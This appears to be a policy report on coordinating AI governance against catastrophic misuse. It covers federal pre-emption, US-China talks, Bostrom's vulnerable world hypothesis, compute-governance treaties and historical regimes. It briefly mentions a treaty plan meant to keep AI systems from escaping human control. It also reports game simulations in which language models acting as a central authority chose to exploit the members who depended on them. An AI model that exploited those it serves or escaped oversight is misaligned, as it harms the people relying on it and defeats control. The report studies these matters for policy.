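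Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. This is a weakness because the force was set up by a president, so a later president can end it. Clayton's two jobs can also conflict. Companies may hesitate to describe their failures to the country's top intelligence official, although he is well placed to warn them about foreign spies.

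### Washington and Beijing

No court or legislature stands above the United States and China, so they can coordinate only by agreement. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

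A channel between Washington and Beijing could help if, say, a criminal in one country used a model hosted in the other to attack a hospital. The two governments could tell each other that neither had ordered the attack and ask the host to cut the criminal off. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. This makes sense, because an official who receives an alarming call has to decide whether to believe the caller.

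Few details are available so far. An investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would staff each end of the line. Before the presidents met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

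Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections.

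None of these candidates can do all four tasks:

| Candidate | Minimum standard | Information | Conflicts | Failing centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance coordination committee | Can propose one | Yes | Can mediate | No |
| Network of institutes | Can agree on test methods | Yes, between governments | No | No |
| Standards bodies | Can write one, but need others to enforce it | Some | Only over the wording of standards | No |
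| White House accord and Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary, for six companies | Beginning to | Between federal agencies | Only through agencies with legal powers |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No | Planned | Through diplomacy | No |

Coordinators without coercive power are fairly good at passing on information, but they cannot compel a careless provider to improve. That requires law, and Americans disagree about who should make it.

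### A floor or a ceiling?

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A floor overrides only weaker state laws. A ceiling also overrides stronger ones. If *f* is the strictness of the federal rule and *s*ᵢ that of state *i*, the rule that applies in the state is:

$$\text{Floor: } r_i = \max(f, s_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Ceiling: } r_i = f$$

Suppose the federal rule scores 4 out of 10 for protection, California's scores 7, and another state has no rule. If the federal rule is a floor, which states can exceed, the required level is 7 in California and 4 in the other state. If it is a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, the required level is 4 in both. The lowest required level, which matters most against a misuser searching for the weakest provider, is 4 either way. But a ceiling could still reduce protection in every state, because a large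 developer that serves customers everywhere may otherwise find it easier to follow California's rule nationwide.

A ceiling also stops states from experimenting. They can still enforce the federal rule, but they can't write a better one. On this subject, they are no longer centres in Carlisle's sense and are more like the precinct captain whose discretion comes from headquarters.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft in June 2026 proposed a shorter freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states responded with a letter warning that the industry would use the provision to get state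 measures struck down in court.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their power to protect minors and to regulate how people and businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the penalties.

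On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary that would turn this ceiling into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues note a report that Trahan may go ahead without him when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Neither majority is large enough by itself to override a presidential veto.

The case for a ceiling is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued in the December debate that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, Keith reports. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. A floor does not remove such conflicts, since a company may be unable to obey two strict laws at once.

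A floor also depends on somebody being able to rank the laws. One state may require incident reports within a day but no audits, while the federal law requires audits but allows two weeks for a report. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which is "more protective". Courts would probably have to decide, and companies might wait years for a clear answer. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would help, because the state's faster deadline and the federal audit requirement could then both apply.

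The White House's stronger argument is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". West Basin's water producers handed part of their problem to a wider district for much the same reason. But the district did not stop them from managing their own wells carefully, so an interstate problem justifies a national minimum standard more clearly than a national limit on how strict state rules can be.

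In its framework, the administration also says that states should not penalise developers for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Such acts include most of the misuse this report covers. If Congress adopted that rule without creating a federal duty to guard against misuse, developers would have less reason to guard against it.

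### Too weak or too strong

A coordinator that relies on goodwill will mostly attract careful companies, and improving a strong provider hardly helps when people who want to misuse a model can go to a weak one. Giving the coordinator power to inspect every provider, write the rules and shut down models could raise standards at the weakest providers, but it might also create the single centre that polycentric theory was meant to avoid. The coordinator's mistakes would then affect everyone, and a company or president who captured it would control the whole system.

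One way to keep a coordinator from replacing the other centres is to limit its strongest powers to named severe risks. The FRONTIER Act tries this by letting the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, by the scale of the harm and its cause. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

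Fraud, deepfakes and chatbots for children would stay outside this power. The time limits also matter, because an emergency measure that ends automatically is harder to turn into ordinary control. But a secretary could keep renewing an order, and courts often defer to officials on matters of security.

Another weakness is that the power covers only developers above the computing threshold in California's law, so it leaves out companies that merely host a model. The new official who would administer the act could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them as smaller models become more capable. It makes more sense to limit a coordinator's power by the severity of the risk than by the size of the company, because people who want to misuse a model can choose one from a small company.

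A second reply is to divide the tasks. As in aviation, one body could collect reports of near misses and another could issue fines. Standards bodies could write the tests, licensed auditors could run them, and courts could settle disputes. Each would depend on the others, so capturing one would not be enough to control the system. But action would be slower and officials could more easily blame each other, as they did in the Eastern Cape, unless the law named who must act and by when.

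A coordinator can also set the required result and leave the method to each provider. It might require that expert testers fail to get dangerous help in a fixed number of attempts, without saying whether the provider should use filters, account checks or a differently trained model. This raises the minimum standard while keeping some variety in how safeguards work, but it depends on good tests.

Even a narrow emergency power can fail if only one official holds it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could still misjudge it or give in to pressure. Congress could add a backup by letting state attorneys general ask a court to order a prompt decision. This would not let them switch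 off models themselves, but the secretary would have to explain a refusal to a judge.

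## Would a single authority guard better against catastrophic misuse?

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would apply only within the United States. If the secretary of commerce suspended a dangerous model, a provider in another country could keep offering an equally capable one. Some people conclude that guarding against rare, high-consequence misuse requires monocentric governance on a world scale, meaning a single body with final authority over every government.

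The argument for a single authority is that one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and misusers can work through whichever country has the weakest safeguards. Everyone's safety then depends on that country's safeguards. Voluntary bodies can ask it to improve them but can't force it to. On this view, only an authority with power over all countries could do that.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

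The best-known version of the argument for a single authority comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists did not know that when they began their research. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce a technology as dangerous as the imagined bomb. Civilisation would then almost certainly be devastated unless governments became far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, which is far worse than most attacks that would count as mass-casualty misuse.

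Some people would use such a technology even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 such people in a world of 8 billion. To kill 15 percent of humanity, each would have to kill 1.2 million. If the technology lets one person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that it is destructive enough for them to do this is 98 percent. With only 500 such people, the chance is still 90 percent.

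Deterrence doesn't help much either, because these people accept the consequences of being caught, so they have to be stopped before they act. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and officers check whatever its software flags as suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. If one malicious use of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused to watch its residents this closely, perhaps to protect their privacy, would endanger all the others, and some global institution would have to force it to comply.

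Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for the danger to appear and then cooperate. The Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new discovery might also leave only days to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system.

He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or say whether the protection would be worth the loss of freedom. Under his argument, states would do the policing and the global institution would need power only over dangers that could devastate civilisation, so one agency would not have to run everything. He also suggests a much milder measure for biology, which is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This would strengthen a check that many misusers would have to get past to cause harm, whichever AI model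 they used.

### A world regime for computing power

The most detailed recent plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could make these limits useless.

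They offer rough estimates for the weakest-jurisdiction premise. An American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their coalition could therefore sanction countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt those countries' projects.

The plan is mainly meant to stop AI systems from escaping human control. Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce misuse too, and it would prevent anyone from gaining access to some future AI abilities. But it deliberately preserves access to current AI. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained with about four times the computing power that the plan would allow, can already be downloaded and run on 16 H100s. Someone who could do harm with such a model could do so outside the monitored facilities.

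The plan is also less monocentric than it first appears. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and each country would verify compliance independently. Power would be highly concentrated, but neither government would have final authority over the other.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way. An international body would set standards and keep a register of advanced chips, while national agencies would inspect shipments, issue licences and punish violations. The paper calls the result a "Compute Pause Button", which does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such proposals depend on tools that governments cannot yet rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training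 run involved.

Political support is also incomplete. In September 2026, 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, proposed exploring a global body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). China does say it wants the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. In October, about 400 scientists asked for a narrower body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and keep a register of security incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

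### What history suggests about central bodies

Three researchers compared centralised and fragmented arrangements well before the present models existed. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew six considerations from the history of treaties and international organisations:

| Consideration | Historical example | Does it favour one body? |
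|---|---|---|
| Political power | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | Yes |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of environmental agreements made countries pay for separate meetings and reports | Yes |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | No |
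| Breadth or depth | Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that the United States could join | No |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to forums they preferred; campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and won a ban in another | Depends |
| Policy coordination | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but it took decades | Depends |

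Larger negotiations tend to take longer. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. AI negotiations may be slower still, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. But IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points out that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Both started with a limited group of countries, so they are better evidence for quick action by such a group than by the whole world.

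A single body may also be easier to capture, since a company has to lobby only one institution. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. But they acknowledge that a powerful company also has an advantage when there are many forums, because it can afford to send people to all of them.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) does not favour either side. It argues that a well-designed central body with a manageable remit could do better than fragmented governance, but a badly designed one could lock in its faults and block later attempts to build a better one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to continue for the time being. They recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, and whether they coordinate and fill gaps without central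 direction.

Two of their points need adjusting for catastrophic misuse. They observe that a decentralised regime fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once, but a misuser may need only one of them to fail. The trade-off between strict rules and broad membership also becomes harder. Closing the gap left by the weakest jurisdiction requires strict rules and nearly universal membership, the combination treaties have had the most trouble achieving. Rules for advanced chips might avoid part of this trade-off because only a few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them.

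### Who would restrain the authority?

Bostrom himself warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, people might never be able to show that another arrangement works better. A surveillance system built to find terrorists could also be used to find dissidents. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would create some authoritarian risk, but they consider it smaller than the risk on the present course.

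A single authority can also fail in less dramatic ways. In 2026, the American government suspended Anthropic's most capable model under export controls, which took it offline for everyone. Two weeks later, it released the model to about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, according to *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026). A single authority could evidently act fast, but it also decided who got the model back, and people in other countries had no vote.

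Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, said in one speech that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, and that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin" (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). These positions are compatible if the international body inspects AI systems without controlling them.

People can sometimes restrain an authority by leaving it. In the *Delegation Dilemma* game of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, this becomes less effective as a group grows, because members save more by sharing the fixed cost but the centre loses less when one of them leaves. Rearranged to show the limit on size, the condition for exit to deter exploitation is:

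$$m(m-1) \le \frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,\delta^{L}}{d\,(1-\delta^{L})}$$

As before, *m* is the size of the group, *κ* its shared cost, *d* the centre's gain per round from exploiting a member, *L* the number of rounds in the lock-in, *δ* the chance of another round, and *α* the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves afterwards.

Suppose *κ* is 1, *d* is 0.3, *α* is 1 and *δ*ᴸ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1), or 30. The largest group that meets the condition has six members, because 6 × 5 = 30 and 7 × 6 = 42. If exploited members notice and leave only a fifth of the time, the right-hand side falls to 6 and the limit to three members. For an organisation the size of the United Nations, which has 193 members, the right-hand side would have to be at least 37,056.

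If nobody can leave a world authority, *α* is zero, and exit can't restrain a group of any size. Such an authority wouldn't necessarily abuse its members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal penalties or members leaving together could keep a larger group honest. Most people can't easily leave their country either, and they rely on elections and courts. A world authority would need substitutes for these before it received its powers.

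Letting countries leave a treaty also creates a misuse risk that the model omits. A country that can leave can put pressure on whoever runs the treaty, but it can also drop its safeguards and host the providers that misusers are looking for. Making it harder to leave reduces that risk but also weakens countries' ability to put pressure on the central authority.

The simulations with language models fit the theory in one respect, which is that both models exploited members more often in groups above the theoretical limit of seven. GPT-6 Sol started new exploitation in 44 percent of decisions in these larger groups, compared with 31 percent in groups of three to seven. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 28 and 21 percent. The starting point may also matter. After the opening period, centres exploited ordinary members 53 percent of the time in runs that began with one big group, and 42 percent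 in runs that began with independent agents. There were only five runs of each kind, so the gap could be partly luck.

None of this shows whether one centre or several would stop more misuse. The game has no outside attacker and no safeguards. Exploitation in the game only moves gains from members to their centre, and how fairly a centre treats its members doesn't determine how good its safeguards are.

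### Smallpox and nuclear safeguards

Two real regimes have dealt with mass death on a world scale. Both are often cited as successes of central authority, but each left much of the work to others:

| Task | Smallpox eradication | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and rules | WHO's member states, together | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements with the IAEA |
| Daily work | National health services and local vaccinators | National authorities and plant operators |
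| Checking the results | International commissions | IAEA inspectors |
| Dealing with holdouts | Persuasion, money and advisers | Reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. As long as the disease survived in one country, travellers could carry it to others, and everyone had to keep vaccinating. In the intensified campaign it began in 1967, WHO had laboratories test vaccines and helped countries share what they learned, but it could not order a government to take part.

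One of the smallpox campaign's best methods came from the field. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so they vaccinated the people around each known case. This stopped the local outbreak, and other countries adopted and adapted the method. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

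The smallpox eradication campaign shows that many centres can fix a weakest link without a world government when they all want the same result. It is less reassuring about deliberate harm, because a virus doesn't look for the country with the worst health service or hide its purpose from officials, and smallpox produces a visible rash. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, but according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, it also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, and the eradication regime did not prevent it from doing so.

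Nuclear safeguards are designed with cheating in mind. IAEA inspectors visit declared facilities, install cameras, take samples and check each country's accounts of its nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, which accept these controls in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it the most successful model for preventing catastrophic nuclear misuse, though they concede that enforcement has been difficult. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

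An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went there, but advocates of a single authority credit the inspectors with the discovery. The agency did confirm what had happened, but it helped that somebody outside the system was also looking.

IAEA safeguards are designed to catch governments that divert material to weapons, while each country is responsible for guarding its own material against thieves and terrorists. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon, but local guards and the difficulty of making bomb fuel have contributed at least as much to this record as international inspection. Inspectors can count advanced chips, as they can uranium, but they can't count copies of an open-weight model.

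### Which premises decide the matter?

The argument for a world authority is strongest for contagious pathogens, where one successful misuse might be enough to cause a catastrophe. One success is not enough in fraud and most computer intrusions, so a central authority would sacrifice local experiments for little gain. The weakest jurisdiction also determines everyone's safety only if no good check remains at a later stage. A country with strict DNA suppliers does not protect its neighbours from a careless supplier elsewhere, but it can protect its own hospitals' computers from intruders who got help from a foreign model.

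Dealing with holdouts may not require a world authority. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with poor controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. The task force can't give any government an order, but ignoring it is expensive. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest similar pressure for AI, such as cutting violators off from chipmaking machines and design software. This could work on a small country that depends on foreign technology, but it would work much less well on the United States or China.

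A further premise usually goes unstated, which is that the authority would be competent and honest. Recall that if three providers each fail independently 10 percent of the time, a misuser who can try them all succeeds 27 percent of the time. An authority that imposed one equally good safeguard on all three would reduce this to 10 percent. But suppose there is a probability *c* that the authority is so badly run, or so thoroughly captured, that its safeguards stop nobody. The misuser's chance of success is then:

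$$0.1(1-c) + c = 0.1 + 0.9c$$

The authority improves on three separate providers only if *c* is below about 19 percent. With ten providers, whose combined failure rate is 65 percent, the threshold rises to 61 percent. These figures are biased towards the authority because they ignore any harm it might do with its own powers.

Several governments enforcing the same minimum standard would also reduce the misuser's chance to 10 percent, and if one government were captured, the standard would still apply everywhere else. The others would have to close the gap in that government's territory by restricting its providers' access to chips and customers. Whether they could do so depends mostly on which country it is. Nobody has a good answer if it is the United States or China, and a world authority would not solve the problem, because neither country would be bound by it without agreeing to join.
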